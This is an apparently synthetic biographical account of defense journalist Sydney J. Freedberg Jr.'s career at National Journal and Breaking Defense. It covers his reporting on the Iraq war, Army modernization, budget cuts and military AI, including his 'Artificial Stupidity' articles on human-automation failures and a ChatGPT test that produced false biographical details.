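# Sydney J. Freedberg Jr.: career of a defense journalist, from National Journal to Breaking Defense

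## Education and the National Journal years

Sydney J. Freedberg Jr. is an American journalist who has covered the United States military since 1997. He started covering it at National Journal, a Washington magazine on politics and policy, and in 2011 began writing for the website now called Breaking Defense. He was the site's deputy editor for its first decade and is now a contributing editor who focuses on cyber, robotics and artificial intelligence. This account is based on his short Breaking Defense profile, which does not include his job title at National Journal or the month he moved.

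A beat is the subject or institution that a reporter covers continuously, and Freedberg has covered defense throughout his career. A byline is the author's name on a published article, and it is the basic evidence of who wrote what and when. A deputy editor is the second-ranking editor of a publication, while a contributing editor is usually an established writer who contributes regularly but doesn't run the newsroom.

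The two employers also publish different kinds of journalism. Mullin (2016), writing for the journalism institute Poynter, called National Journal a "ruminative magazine on politics and policy." Breaking Defense is a trade publication, written for people in a particular industry or profession. Its entry on Small Wars Journal describes a parent company, Breaking Media, that supplies "trade-specific news" to senior executives. A congressional aide who reads a policy magazine may need to understand tanks one week and health care the next, so the writer has to explain a weapons program from the beginning. Many readers of a defense trade site already know the program and want to learn what has changed. Freedberg's National Journal articles suit the policy magazine's readers. They are long, and in one he explains why a civilian cellphone can fit in a pocket before explaining why an Army radio cannot.

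### Education, and a namesake

Freedberg holds degrees from Harvard, Cambridge and Georgetown, according to his Breaking Defense profile, which does not list their subjects, levels or years.

Readers may confuse Freedberg with Sydney P. Freedberg, an investigative reporter, partly because both attended Harvard. Sydney P. Freedberg earned a bachelor's degree in history and literature there, worked for the Miami Herald, the St. Petersburg Times and Bloomberg, among others, and later for the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, and was a member of Pulitzer Prize-winning teams. The defense reporter has neither the Pulitzers nor the history and literature degree. The middle initial and the "Jr." are the quickest way to tell the two bylines apart.

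### Where the National Journal articles survive

Much of Freedberg's magazine work is now easiest to find on the website of Government Executive, which covers the management of the federal government. The work is there because Atlantic Media, David G. Bradley's company, published both Government Executive and National Journal, according to the company's entry on Small Wars Journal. Government Executive (2013) also described itself as part of Atlantic Media when it announced the launch of a sister publication, Defense One. National Journal later became a website for subscribers, which has probably made the copies on Government Executive's site more important.

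The evidence that these articles come from National Journal is slightly stronger for some than for others. A French-language site reprinted one as *L'Irak leur montre leurs erreurs* (2006), with Freedberg's byline, the magazine's name and the date April 24, 2006. In an October 2007 article, two interviewees speak to "National Journal" by name. The articles from 2008 and 2009 do not name the magazine, but they carry the same byline on the same site, and a prize jury's citation for 2010 still listed Freedberg as working at the magazine.

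The author archive at Government Executive lists 20 headlines under Freedberg's name. Several concern which troops would go to Iraq and when, including the shift of the burden from the reserves to regular troops and the later mobilization of National Guard units. Others cover a joint pilot program of the Pentagon and the Department of Veterans Affairs to overhaul veterans' treatment, and a campaign by veterans' groups to get health care money on the first day of each fiscal year. There are also articles on a new bomber, Boeing's chances of winning Air Force contracts, the defense views of John McCain and Barack Obama, and the awkward position of the director of national intelligence. The list is good evidence for Freedberg's last years at National Journal, but it omits the April 2006 article and goes back only to about 2007, so it provides almost no evidence about his first ten years there.

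### Reporting on the Iraq war

In the spring of 2006, three years into the Iraq War, Freedberg went to Fort Benning, the Army's infantry training center in Georgia, to learn what lessons soldiers had brought back. For *Infantry transformed by new tools, training* (Government Executive, 2006), he interviewed drill sergeants and officers, many of them Iraq veterans, as well as Marine Corps instructors and equipment specialists.

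They described large changes in a short time. Soldiers now wore ceramic plates that could stop a rifle bullet. Optical sights, once limited to snipers and commandos, had become common, and every squad had at least one radio. But extra armor for the shoulders and thighs had increased the weight of the protective kit from 16 pounds to 33, and the average infantryman carried 65 to 90 pounds into combat. A squad also carried nine kinds of batteries. Col. Robert Radcliffe, who oversaw the development of infantry equipment, traced these problems to the budget: the rifle had one funding line and the radio another, and nobody had designed the soldier's gear as a single system, the way the Army designs a tank.

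Freedberg concluded that the equipment helped soldiers only if they had trained for it, writing that "technology without training can get them killed." American troops had the advantage at night in Iraq partly because of night-vision devices, but also because the services had worked since Vietnam on fighting in the dark without them. Better gun sights did not help a soldier too frightened or angry to use them, so instructors at Fort Benning scored recruits on the targets they left alone as well as the ones they hit.

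Everyone quoted in that article was serving in the military, had retired from it or worked for it. Those sources suit a report on what the military has learned about its own craft, but they are a narrow base for judging how well the lessons held up in Iraq. Freedberg drew on a wider set of sources for Government Executive's *Thin line separates aggressive fighting from war crimes* (2007), about the line between lawful killing and murder. The article opens with Robert Pennington, a young Marine whose squad executed an Iraqi man in Hamdaniya in 2006 and planted a rifle and a shovel on the body. Pennington received an eight-year prison sentence, and Lt. Gen. James Mattis ordered his release within months.

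Freedberg interviewed commanders, an anthropologist, a Red Cross spokesman, a former chief Army adviser on the law of war, Pennington's lawyer and a psychologist who treated combat veterans. He also used some 10,000 pages of documents that the American Civil Liberties Union had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, which indicated that the Army had filed charges in only 22 cases of wrongful killing since the war began. Estimates of the number of Iraqi civilians killed by coalition forces ranged from 11,000 to a disputed 186,000.

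Part of the explanation was legal. International law forbids directly targeting civilians, but it allows accidental deaths unless they are "excessive" in relation to the military need, and commanders judge what is excessive. The military set its own, stricter rules of engagement for American troops, which required, for instance, a sign of hostile intent before a soldier could fire in self-defense. Commanders decided which cases to bring to trial, and military juries heard them.

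Much of the article is about how to avoid the split-second decision. At checkpoints early in the war, American soldiers held up an open palm to mean "stop." A Marine specialist in foreign cultures told Freedberg that the gesture meant "welcome, come forward" in Iraq, and troops shot at families who obeyed it. Traffic signs, barriers and lights reduced such shootings, and payments to bereaved families, capped at $2,500 for a wrongful death, sometimes averted revenge. Freedberg judged that these measures could contain the harm but never end it. The article is wide-ranging but quotes no Iraqis.

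Freedberg also drew on interviews with veterans for a lecture at Dartmouth College, "Policy at the Sharp End: Listening to Veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan." *The Military Today And Its Distance from Us*, Beard's undated account in a student newspaper, misspells Freedberg's name but records some of the stories. In one, a commander would lock down a whole city block so that he could enter an informant's house without making the man a target. Freedberg told the audience that the aim was to pass on what professionals had to say about carrying out national policy, not to pity victims, praise heroes or convict criminals.

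### Worn-out equipment and the cost of replacing it

Freedberg's *On the sea and in the air, military bills come due* (Government Executive, 2008) examined what it would cost to replace the planes and ships of the 1980s, and whether Congress would pay for them while also funding the war in Iraq. The Air Force's chief wanted an extra $20 billion a year, and outside analysts thought the Navy needed about the same.

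The shortage dated from the end of the Cold War. Defense spending fell by $42 billion between 1990 and 1994, and about $39 billion of that was cut from research, development and procurement. The Air Force almost stopped buying combat aircraft, and the average age of its fighters rose from under 10 years to more than 20. The Navy kept building ships, but slowly, and retired old ones early, which left it with a fairly young fleet half its former size.

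Yet both services could hit far more targets than before. Guided bombs made up less than 7 percent of the ordnance dropped on Iraq in 1991 and nearly all of it by 2008. Electronics had improved quickly while the vehicles that carried them wore out. Freedberg cited an Air Force general in support of the services' case, and members of Congress and Defense Secretary Robert Gates in support of restraint. Gates had pointed out that the new F-22 fighter had not flown one mission in either war. The article does not settle whether the services would get the money or whether the planned purchases were the right ones.

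### Future Combat Systems and the battlefield network

Of Freedberg's work for National Journal, his reporting on Future Combat Systems (FCS), the Army's main modernization program of the 2000s, most resembles his later technology coverage. Government Executive's *Army modernization project faces uncertain future* (2009) describes the program's origins. Gen. Eric Shinseki, then the Army's chief of staff, outlined the idea in 1999. He wanted 20-ton vehicles that were light enough to fly to a crisis in large numbers but had the firepower and protection of 70-ton tanks. By 2009 the plan combined armored vehicles, drones, ground robots and sensors with a mobile computer network that required an estimated 95 million lines of code.

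Six months earlier, Freedberg had watched some of this equipment at work in Texas. Government Executive's *Army struggles toward goal of wi-fi infantry* (2008) begins at Fort Bliss, where soldiers sent a 30-pound robot with cameras into a mock village whose buildings had gaps instead of doors. When a visitor asked how the robot would handle a real door, a soldier chuckled, and the Army declined to discuss it. A small drone had trouble taking off, and an officer blamed clouds for affecting its satellite link.

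Freedberg argued that the robots mattered less than a set of olive-drab boxes in the back of a Humvee. The boxes were the core of a military network, the radios, data links, software and computers through which forces share information and commands. Troops in Iraq already had Blue Force Tracker, which displayed the position of friendly units on a digital map and carried text messages, but it had too little capacity for pictures and worked only in vehicles. The test commander, Col. Emmett Schaill, had experienced the limits himself in Iraq in 2005. It had taken him hours to get photographs from one part of the brigade to another, and insurgents shot him in the arm when he went to investigate a car bomb without a drone to scout ahead.

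Freedberg explained that this was hard because a civilian phone depends on fixed towers nearby, and an army on the move has none. A soldier's radio must therefore transmit with 10 to 20 times the power of a normal cellphone, according to an executive at General Dynamics, one of the contractors, and it needs more processing to pick out weak signals. Vehicles also had limited electrical power, and some Bradley infantry carriers already suffered brownouts when the crew switched on too much equipment at once.

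The Army had made the problem worse by dividing it among four programs, each with its own managers and schedule. FCS was developing the network equipment for vehicles. A second program covered soldiers on foot, a third the radios that both would use, and a fourth the links to higher headquarters. Of the 44 technologies the Army considered critical to FCS, 26 concerned the network, and government auditors had rated only two sets of technologies as fully mature. The Army had also put off the formal test by a year while describing its new plan as an "acceleration." Rep. Neil Abercrombie, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge, scorned that word but agreed with the engineers that "the key to all of this is the network."

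The article also followed up a 2006 story in which Freedberg reported from Fort Benning that the Army was about to try out Land Warrior, a wearable computer and radio kit, on more than 400 soldiers. Two years later, he reported that the battalion had thrown out 7 of the kit's 17 pounds, including a rifle-mounted camera, and kept the rest for leaders only. The Army canceled the program in 2007 and then revived it under another name. One night in Baquba, Lt. Daniel Lowe had used the kit's digital map to reunite two halves of a platoon under fire when their voice radios failed. The article is strongest where it sets such detail from users against the official account of a program.

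In March 2009 it was unclear whether FCS would survive. The Army had long told Congress that the parts were too interdependent to separate. Freedberg quoted a congressional staffer who wanted to split FCS into three programs, one each for the vehicles, the network and the robots. On June 23 the Pentagon formally canceled FCS and replaced it with several smaller programs (Robinson, 2009, *DOD memo sets tone for Army's future after FCS*). The outcome was close to the staffer's proposal, but Freedberg had noted that the view was common in Washington, so the match suggests that he chose his sources well rather than that he had a scoop.

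Frank Hoffman, a retired Marine, had told Freedberg for the article that the Army was "right for the wrong reasons," because a force built for high-end war also suited the fighting in Iraq. Gates, however, thought the new manned vehicles did not adequately reflect the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan, according to IEEE Spectrum's *US Army's Future Combat Systems Program Formally Terminated*. By the time of his decision, the Army had spent about $18 billion on research and development, and auditors had raised their estimate of the code to 114 million lines.

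### The 2010 honorable mention

Military Reporters & Editors, a journalists' association, gave Freedberg an honorable mention for his 2010 work in the category for domestic print coverage by smaller publications. James Kitfield, also of National Journal, won that category and the small-market prize for foreign coverage. The judges, all from Northwestern University's Medill journalism school, praised Freedberg's "flair in writing" and "close, incisive analysis" and cited his range of subjects from the air war in Afghanistan to new Army tank systems, according to the association's release, which Poynter (2011) published.

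Freedberg placed second, behind a colleague, and the judges were independent of the magazine. The association announced the results in September 2011, the year he began writing for the new site.

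## Deputy editor at Breaking Defense: the Army, budgets and military networks

The new site was AOL Defense, one of three trade sites that the internet company AOL launched in 2011, alongside others on energy and government. Saba reported for Reuters, in *AOL launches professional division*, that the sites would have no subscription fee or print edition. Colin Clark, the founding editor, had covered Congress and intelligence for the trade paper Space News. In January 2011 he was still running DoD Buzz, a Pentagon news site where more than three-quarters of the stories had the same byline, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *DoD Buzz* (2011).

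MediaPost's *HuffPo Launches AOL Industry Unit, HuffPo Canada* (2011) listed AOL Defense as "coming soon" on May 26, 2011. On July 13, AOL (2011) described its government site as the third of its industry sites to launch, so the defense site probably opened between those two dates. AOL sold the group to Breaking Media in February 2013, according to Nieman Lab's *AOL*, and AOL Defense became Breaking Defense.

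### Readers and advertisers

AOL designed the sites for executives and officials and planned to make money from advertising. Advertisements were due to start on June 1, 2011, on AOL Energy, the first site to open, according to ClickZ's *AOL Trade Media Project Aims for Social Content Sharing*. The defense site soon had readers inside the Pentagon. The June 30, 2012, issue of the Department of Defense's *Early Bird*, a digest of press coverage, included one of Freedberg's reports alongside items from Reuters and Politico.

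Breaking Defense's *2024 Media Information* (2024), a brochure for advertisers, lists 750,000 visits a month and 60,000 subscribers to the daily newsletter. The company sells banner advertisements, webcasts and "Branded Journalism," which includes articles and white papers made for a client. The brochure dates from after Freedberg's time as deputy editor, and its figures are a sales pitch, but it shows that defense marketers pay for a publication that reports on their industry. The site's staff page lists the sales team separately from the reporters, which suggests some protection against advertisers influencing coverage. However, the brochure offers clients a "team of media professionals" without specifying whether it includes news reporters. According to its entry on Small Wars Journal, the site also publishes "senior defense industry contributors," so the byline matters more there than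 at a newspaper that relies on its own staff.

### From columnist to deputy editor

According to his Breaking Defense profile, Freedberg mainly covered the Army as deputy editor, a job it dates to the site's "first decade." That date is approximate, because a note at the end of his oldest article in the site's archive, *Carter Approves Army's Ground Combat Vehicle* (2011), names Carlo Munoz as deputy editor and describes Freedberg only as the producer of a website, Learning From Veterans. The article refers to a Pentagon review on July 21 and another "next month," in August, so it must have appeared in the last days of July 2011.

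In the first four of the archive's eight entries from 2011, Freedberg argued for a new armored vehicle, better management of experienced soldiers, lasting support for veterans and a different kind of military pension. In Breaking Defense's *The Next Ten Years* (2011), he reminded readers that the country would still have veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan in the 2080s. The last four entries are mostly news. They cover a plan to strengthen the Army's 7,000 infantry squads, advice from retired generals, and a promise from Michèle Flournoy, the Pentagon's policy chief, to manage the coming cuts well.

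The pension column at Breaking Defense is a good example of the earlier kind. Service members received half pay for life if they left after 20 years, but nothing if they left a day sooner. As a result, only 7 percent of those with 15 to 19 years of service left the military, compared with 76 percent of those with 20 to 25 years. Several reformers wanted to reduce the pension and replace part of it with payments that the services could adjust. Freedberg argued that this would save the government little for years, because nobody proposed to cut the pensions of existing retirees. He thought the real attraction was that the services could shrink without buying out their most senior people. His most direct evidence was a slide in a proposal by the Defense Business Board, a Pentagon advisory panel.

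He then proposed his own plan, hedged with "I suspect," in which benefits would start earlier, rise with each reenlistment and be protected by law. He added that any such plan would need modeling and a pilot test. He gave less support for his forecast that the reformers' version would lower morale and drive out good troops, citing no survey or earlier case.

### The Ground Combat Vehicle

The Army wanted the Ground Combat Vehicle to replace the M2 Bradley, an infantry carrier in service since 1981. The program was an attempt to salvage part of Future Combat Systems, and Freedberg had followed it from the start. In *The Army Looks Beyond Afghanistan*, written for National Journal, Freedberg (2009) described a closed-door meeting with more than 350 contractors about the vehicle's requirements.

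By July 2011 the Army had restarted the program once, after companies warned that the armor it wanted would make the vehicle weigh 50 to 70 tons. It had also lowered its cost target from $24 million to $10 million per vehicle. The program would still cost $40 billion, and senior defense officials doubted that the military could afford it.

Freedberg wrote that losing the vehicle would be a tragedy, because ten years of casualties from roadside bombs had shown that troops needed a safer way to move around. Any future enemy could copy such simple weapons. The Army, he wrote, had added armor to the Humvee until its weight doubled from 2.5 tons to 5, and had then turned to mine-resistant trucks of 10 to 40 tons. The trucks handled poorly off the road, but leaving the road was the best way to avoid a bomb. The eight-wheeled Stryker coped better with rough ground, but bombs had destroyed even some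 of the heaviest Strykers. In the worst parts of Baghdad, soldiers rode in Bradleys, and commanders often sent 70-ton M1 tanks, which have no room for passengers, ahead to set off the bombs first.

That left the Bradley as the best-protected transport for infantry, and Freedberg thought some of its faults could not be fixed. A new generator could stop the brownouts he had reported in 2008. But a Bradley carried at most six infantrymen, while a Stryker carried nine, so a Bradley unit needed at least 50 percent more vehicles to move the same number of soldiers. The hull was also too close to the ground, and raising it is the simplest way to reduce the force of an explosion from below. Freedberg concluded that the Army needed a completely new design, and the Ground Combat Vehicle was the only one available.

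The column is more convincing about the Bradley than about its replacement. Freedberg acknowledged that bombs had destroyed some M1s, which weigh about twice as much as a Bradley, and that heavy armor makes a vehicle less mobile. He didn't explain how the new vehicle would avoid these problems, or why the officials who worried about the cost were wrong.

On August 18, 2011, the Army awarded Ground Combat Vehicle contracts worth $449.9 million to BAE Systems and $439.7 million to General Dynamics, according to its announcement, *Army announces Ground Combat Vehicle contracts* (2011). Eight days later, the losing team of SAIC and Boeing filed a protest that stopped the work, Breaking Defense reported in *Protest Brings Army's Top Program To Grinding Halt* (2011). A member of the U.S. House of Representatives said at a hearing on the 2012 budget that, as they understood it, the vehicle and the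 network were the Army's top two modernization priorities.

The vehicle's weight remained a problem. Freedberg later reported for Breaking Defense that it might be heavier than an M1, based on Congressional Budget Office estimates. In March 2013, AOL Defense's *GCV And Beyond* described a $34 billion program for vehicles that could exceed 70 tons. The Army eventually gave up the program to avoid a gradual loss of readiness, which a headline listed in Breaking Defense's *Congress Must Scrap Generous DoD Benefits For Future Forces* calls "Creeping Hollowness." A plan to spend $131 million on research into future combat vehicles followed, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia.

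In April 2020 the site was covering another project to replace the Bradley, under the headline "OMFV: Can Army Exorcise The Ghost Of FCS?" The headline appears in Small Wars Journal's *Breaking Defense*, a list of the site's articles. Freedberg had complained in 2011 that the Army kept failing to replace its machines from the 1980s, and that was still true nine years later. The Ground Combat Vehicle might not have solved the problem, and its weight suggests that the officials' doubts were reasonable.

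### Reporting on automatic budget cuts

Freedberg's budget coverage mostly reported other people's arguments. Its main subject was sequestration, the automatic spending cuts that a 2011 law would impose if Congress failed to agree on a plan to reduce the deficit. The cuts were due to start on March 1, 2013. In the spring of 2012, Freedberg reported for Breaking Defense that the deputy heads of the Army and Marine Corps had warned Congress that the cuts could force them to discharge up to 225,000 troops before their enlistments ended. In February 2013, he reported that Gen. Ray Odierno, the Army's chief of staff, wanted supporters of the cuts to know that the Army had already made sacrifices.

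Freedberg gives his own opinion in the Ground Combat Vehicle column, but in the Odierno report he relays the general's. He introduced the general's view with a joke, "We already gave at the office," which makes the Army's position easy to remember and probably easier to agree with. Odierno had an interest in the outcome, as did the other officers whose warnings Freedberg passed on.

Freedberg joked about this closeness. In *Amos & Dempsey*, a Breaking Defense article about a conference at the Reagan Library in California, he wrote that the commandant of the Marine Corps sometimes "says 'hey, Sydney!' and hands you his message on a plate." Such access helps a trade reporter, whose readers want to know what the generals think, and gives the generals an easy way to reach Congress and industry.

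Freedberg covered more than one side of the budget debate. In February 2013 he reported on testimony by a former Navy secretary and a retired chief of naval operations, who had both served under Republican presidents. They told a Republican-led committee that the Navy's real trouble was decades of growing bureaucracy, not the Obama administration's budget. In October 2012 he reported for Breaking Defense that the White House budget office had left out an obscure provision that would increase the Pentagon's 2013 cuts by $10.1 billion, from $50.5 billion to $60.6 billion. He later updated the article with an analysis by budget expert Todd Harrison.

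Freedberg made predictions even in news reports. He wrote of the last-minute plans to stop the cuts, "It's almost certain none of them will work." In another report, at Breaking Defense, he expected "open, brutal conflict on Capitol Hill" unless the regular Army and the National Guard settled their budget dispute in private. Trade readers may welcome such judgments from a specialist, but they make his reports less distinct from his columns than the labels suggest.

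### Wargames and network tests

Freedberg's Army reporting in February 2013 was largely about what the service would do after Afghanistan. He visited the Army War College, where officers had begun a wargame hours before North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. The scenario was classified, but Freedberg wrote at Breaking Defense that it was "transparently concerned with North Korea." He reported that the game put more emphasis on speed, while for ten years the Army had relied on large numbers of foot soldiers to protect civilians and hunt insurgents. Because of the secrecy, outsiders could not easily check whether the game supported the lessons officers drew from it.

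Later that month, at the Association of the United States Army's winter meeting in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, he wrote about the Network Integration Evaluations, the Army's twice-yearly field tests of new communications equipment. The tests were a response to failures such as Future Combat Systems. Armed Forces Journal's *Archive for December, 2011* (2011) summed up the approach as "Try before you buy." The Army also used one of the tests, in May and June 2012, to try out foreign candidates for the Ground Combat Vehicle, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV) Program*.

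Freedberg wrote from the companies' point of view. He began with how unnerving it was to learn a program's fate from the small print on a PowerPoint slide, which he used to show how badly the Army and its suppliers communicated. He considered the tests an ambitious attempt to bring new technology into a slow purchasing system. The 2008 reports from Fort Bliss had relied on soldiers who used the equipment, while this one was about the people trying to sell it, who were among the site's intended readers.

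Freedberg also covered subjects other than the Army. Six of the 12 archive entries from February 2013 are mainly about the Army, but in a batch of 14 from October 2012, six are about the Navy and one is about the Army, a single line on a $346 million order for network equipment. The Navy articles explain ships and aircraft in everyday terms. Freedberg wrote that the crews of a new patrol plane would like it best because they would vomit less. The October batch also includes an article on a failed merger between the European defense companies EADS and BAE, with a notice at the top that he had corrected a misquotation.

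### How much he wrote

The author archive gives a rough idea of Freedberg's output. Page 98 has eight entries, including the July 2011 column. Assuming that is the last page, the total would be 1,172 if the other 97 pages have 12 entries each, like the page from February 2013, or 1,366 if they have 14 each, like two pages from 2012.

Neither figure is a count of the articles Freedberg wrote as deputy editor, because the archive also includes his later work, and Breaking Defense was still adding to it in 2026. Also, 9 of the 40 entries on those three pages from 2012 and 2013 are one-line links to something else. The estimate could also be much too low. The 12 entries from February 2013 cover only about two weeks, and ten years at that pace would produce around 3,000, so either Freedberg slowed down considerably or the archive is incomplete.

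### The change of title

In May 2021, *Breaking Defense names Mehta editor-in-chief* (Ahmed, 2021) reported that Aaron Mehta of the rival Defense News would succeed Clark. According to the Breaking Defense announcement, Mehta started on July 6, and Clark planned to move to Australia at the end of the year to lead coverage of Asia and the Pacific. The announcement does not mention Freedberg.

His own title changed around that time, if the "first decade" in his profile is accurate, but the exact date and the reason are unclear. By April 29, 2023, Breaking Defense's staff page listed him as a contributing editor. Ashley Roque was covering land warfare and Jaspreet Gill defense networks, the two beats closest to Freedberg's earlier work. His title later became "Contributing Editor, Advanced Technologies."

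## Reporting on artificial intelligence, autonomy and cyber

Freedberg reported on artificial intelligence (AI) years before it became his stated specialty. While he was deputy editor, Breaking Defense published a series of his articles on the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main AI office. They covered the center's need for more staff, its search for a cloud computing service, and Google's work with it despite earlier disputes over military AI.

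AI was still a small part of Freedberg's writing in 2021. His Breaking Defense profile lists 14 articles from that year. One is about teams of data experts, two are about unmanned aircraft and vehicles, and most of the rest are about ships, artillery, armor, jamming and budgets.

### Centaur chess and the Third Offset

The Third Offset Strategy was a Pentagon plan to stay ahead of China and Russia with AI, robotics and related technology. The United States had twice before used technology to offset the Soviet Union's larger forces, first with nuclear weapons and then with guided weapons. In a 2015 speech, Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work made what he called human-machine teaming central to the new strategy. Computers would gather and sort information so that people could make better decisions faster. Freedberg (2015) explained the idea two days later in Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army*.

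The title comes from chess, where a human and a computer playing as a team are called a centaur, after the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth. The human makes the final decision on each move. In 2005, two amateurs with three personal computers won a tournament against grandmasters and supercomputers. Work thought this result mattered more than the better-known 1997 match in which the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Freedberg saw an obvious appeal for the armed forces, which were uneasy about letting robots decide to use lethal force.

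Work's best existing example was the F-35 fighter, which combines data from many sensors and displays the result in the pilot's helmet. The Army planned something similar for its Apache helicopters, whose crews would use drones as extensions of their own sensors. But Work thought computers would have to respond without human input to some threats, such as a cyberattack or missiles arriving at six times the speed of sound.

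One chess tournament is weak evidence about war, because chess players can see the whole board and the rules never change. Freedberg also did not ask whether the human partner would still add anything once the software improved. His main outside expert, Paul Scharre, had a close connection to Work, which Freedberg disclosed. Scharre ran a program on future warfare that Work had founded at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, before joining the Pentagon. Scharre supported human-machine teaming but also gave the article's sharpest warning, that the Pentagon's slow bureaucracy turns good ideas into "bloated Death Stars."

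### The "Artificial Stupidity" articles

In three articles titled "Artificial Stupidity," published in June and July 2017, Freedberg examined how people and computers fail together. The articles were part of the Breaking Defense series "The War Algorithm," named for software that could make sense of a battlefield faster than people can, and then advise them or, in missile defense and cyber warfare, act within limits. CNAS credits the second article to Freedberg, and the other two share its sources and first-person interviews.

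The first, Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity*, is about software that works well until its surroundings change. Scharre told Freedberg that automation can go "from super smart to super dumb in an instant." Battlefields have mud, weather and contradictory reports, unlike chess and Go, where every piece has a definite place and every move counts toward victory or defeat. Suchi Saria, a Johns Hopkins researcher who studied AI in medicine, told a conference that performance suffered as soon as conditions differed from those in training. Saria wanted systems to detect unfamiliar situations and alert their human supervisors.

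The Pentagon had promised not to build machines that fire without human intervention, but Freedberg noted that people would still die if software mistook a hospital for a terrorist hideout, or if a robotic truck failed to bring the right ammunition. A user who has only seen the system succeed has little reason to expect such errors and may stop watching for them.

In the second article, *Artificial Stupidity* (Breaking Defense, 2017), Freedberg asked what happens when that user suddenly has to take over. He built the article on three sets of accidents. In 2009, the airspeed indicators on Air France Flight 447 froze, and the autopilot switched itself off for lack of data. The junior pilot kept pulling back on the stick. The automation would have overridden him in normal flight, but it did not do so in the emergency mode. The aircraft stalled and fell into the sea, killing 228 people.

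In 2016 Joshua Brown's Tesla drove into a tractor-trailer that its sensors apparently could not distinguish from the bright sky. Brown often drove with his hands off the wheel, against Tesla's advice. A few weeks before the crash, he had posted a video of the car's Autopilot saving him from a possible collision with a truck.

The third example was the Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the first a British Tornado. The Patriot batteries were in automatic mode, so they fired on incoming threats unless a soldier stopped them. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years of experience with Patriot, traced part of the problem to software from Safeguard, an older defense against nuclear missiles. Safeguard's software was biased toward shooting, because almost anything on its radar would be hostile and one miss could kill millions. Patriot operated at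 lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, and its operators did not know it had the same bias.

After the Tornado's two crewmen died, the Army put the launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. When a sensor fault indicated an incoming Scud missile, an officer who wanted the crews to prepare to fire ordered them to bring their launchers to "ready." This reconnected the launchers to the computer, which fired them, killing a Navy pilot, Lt. Nathan White.

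Freedberg introduced all these accidents as cases in which people couldn't switch quickly enough from watching a computer to directing it. That describes Air France 447 well, but the others less well. Nothing prompted Brown to take over, as Freedberg acknowledged. The officer in the second Patriot accident did intervene, but he misunderstood what his order would do. Hawley's argument that operators often need more expertise as automation increases explains that case better. Freedberg disclosed that Scharre had chosen the examples, and selected failures can explain how such accidents happen but not how common they are.

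Scharre mainly objected to designers taking comfort in having a person "in the loop." If that person has become complacent or inattentive, he said, only "the illusion of human judgment" remains. Igor Cherepinsky worked at the helicopter maker Sikorsky on autonomy, a machine's ability to carry out a task without a person directing each step. He proposed software that stays on for the whole flight, monitors the pilot and hands back control only when the pilot is ready. Cherepinsky was describing his own company's project, and Freedberg gave no test results for it.

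The third article, Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* (2017), is about too little trust in AI. Commanders who cannot understand a program may switch it off and work by hand, which is far too slow against a cyberattack that unfolds in microseconds. Jason Matheny, who directed the intelligence agencies' advanced research office, described a contest open only to software that could explain its reasoning in plain English. Meeting that rule took about half the researchers' effort and reduced performance by 20 to 30 percent, but analysts actually used the resulting tools.

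Sikorsky made a similar trade. It wanted its automated helicopter to fail no more than once in a billion flight hours. Cherepinsky said that nobody could verify machine learning to that standard, so the company chose older programming methods that always produce the same output from the same input. Matheny's account is the most useful evidence in the three articles because it includes a figure for how much was given up to gain trust, although he headed the office that ran the contest.

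Freedberg was warier of trying to win trust by making machines human-like. David Hanson, whose company makes lifelike talking robots, argued that such machines would be more useful, more intelligent and safer. Freedberg reported the argument at length but cautioned readers against attributing human thoughts to software, which he considered more alien than a squid.

The theme of "artificial stupidity" is Freedberg's own, as is the claim that humans and AI together are often "stupider than the sum of their parts." He also wrote that abandoning AI was "not an option," a view he shared with the Pentagon officials he covered. Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, told Breaking Defense in a later interview for the series that he probably wouldn't use the word "stupidity." He said the people who make these mistakes are often quite smart, but the technology is too complex and opaque for them to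 understand fully.

Breaking Defense's *Big Bad Data* (2018) is probably Freedberg's too, because its writer claims the phrase "artificial stupidity" as his own. It describes a danger absent from the 2017 accidents. Deborah Frincke, the National Security Agency's research director, warned that a smart adversary with its own AI would probably be scrutinizing what the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies did.

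### Who took up the articles

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists picked up the first "Artificial Stupidity" article within days. Crowder (2017), in *As if people weren't dumb enough*, quoted the line about the sum of the parts and said more of the series was coming. The short, jokey item credits Breaking Defense without naming Freedberg. Crowder passed the argument on to readers outside the defense trade but did not test it.

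CNAS listed "Centaur Army" and the second "Artificial Stupidity" article on its website. Scharre worked there and was a source for both, so the listings are not independent praise. According to Breaking Defense, the series also drew the attention of Capt. Chris Telley, an Army officer studying at the Naval Postgraduate School.

Others were making much the same argument nine years later. The Military Times opinion article *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) criticized the assumption that a person will catch a system's mistakes in time. Michael Horowitz, who had overseen the office that rewrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, discussed the risks in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. His interviewer concluded that killer drones were less of a worry than generals who trust their dashboards too much. The agreement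 suggests that Freedberg had chosen a lasting problem, but it doesn't show that he influenced either discussion.

### Chatbots and battle plans

Generative AI, which produces new text, code or images, raised the problem of trust again in Freedberg's reporting. Freedberg (2023) interviewed two retired generals who had led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, Jack Shanahan and Michael Groen, for the Breaking Defense article *Pentagon should experiment with AIs like ChatGPT*. Both wanted the Pentagon to experiment with chatbots but not to rely on them yet, because their output included made-up facts.

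The article includes a simple test in which ChatGPT was asked about the generals. ChatGPT described Shanahan as a fighter pilot, an Air Force Academy graduate and an adviser to the AI company DeepMind, none of which was true. A newer version incorrectly listed two children who did not exist. The generals checked the answers themselves, so there is little doubt about the errors.

Freedberg's sources explained that such a language model chooses each word partly at random from a set of likely ones and does not look up facts. The false biography was plausible because many Air Force officers are pilots and academy graduates. Groen thought practical use was "still years away." By September 2026 the Pentagon was using commercial models on classified systems, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

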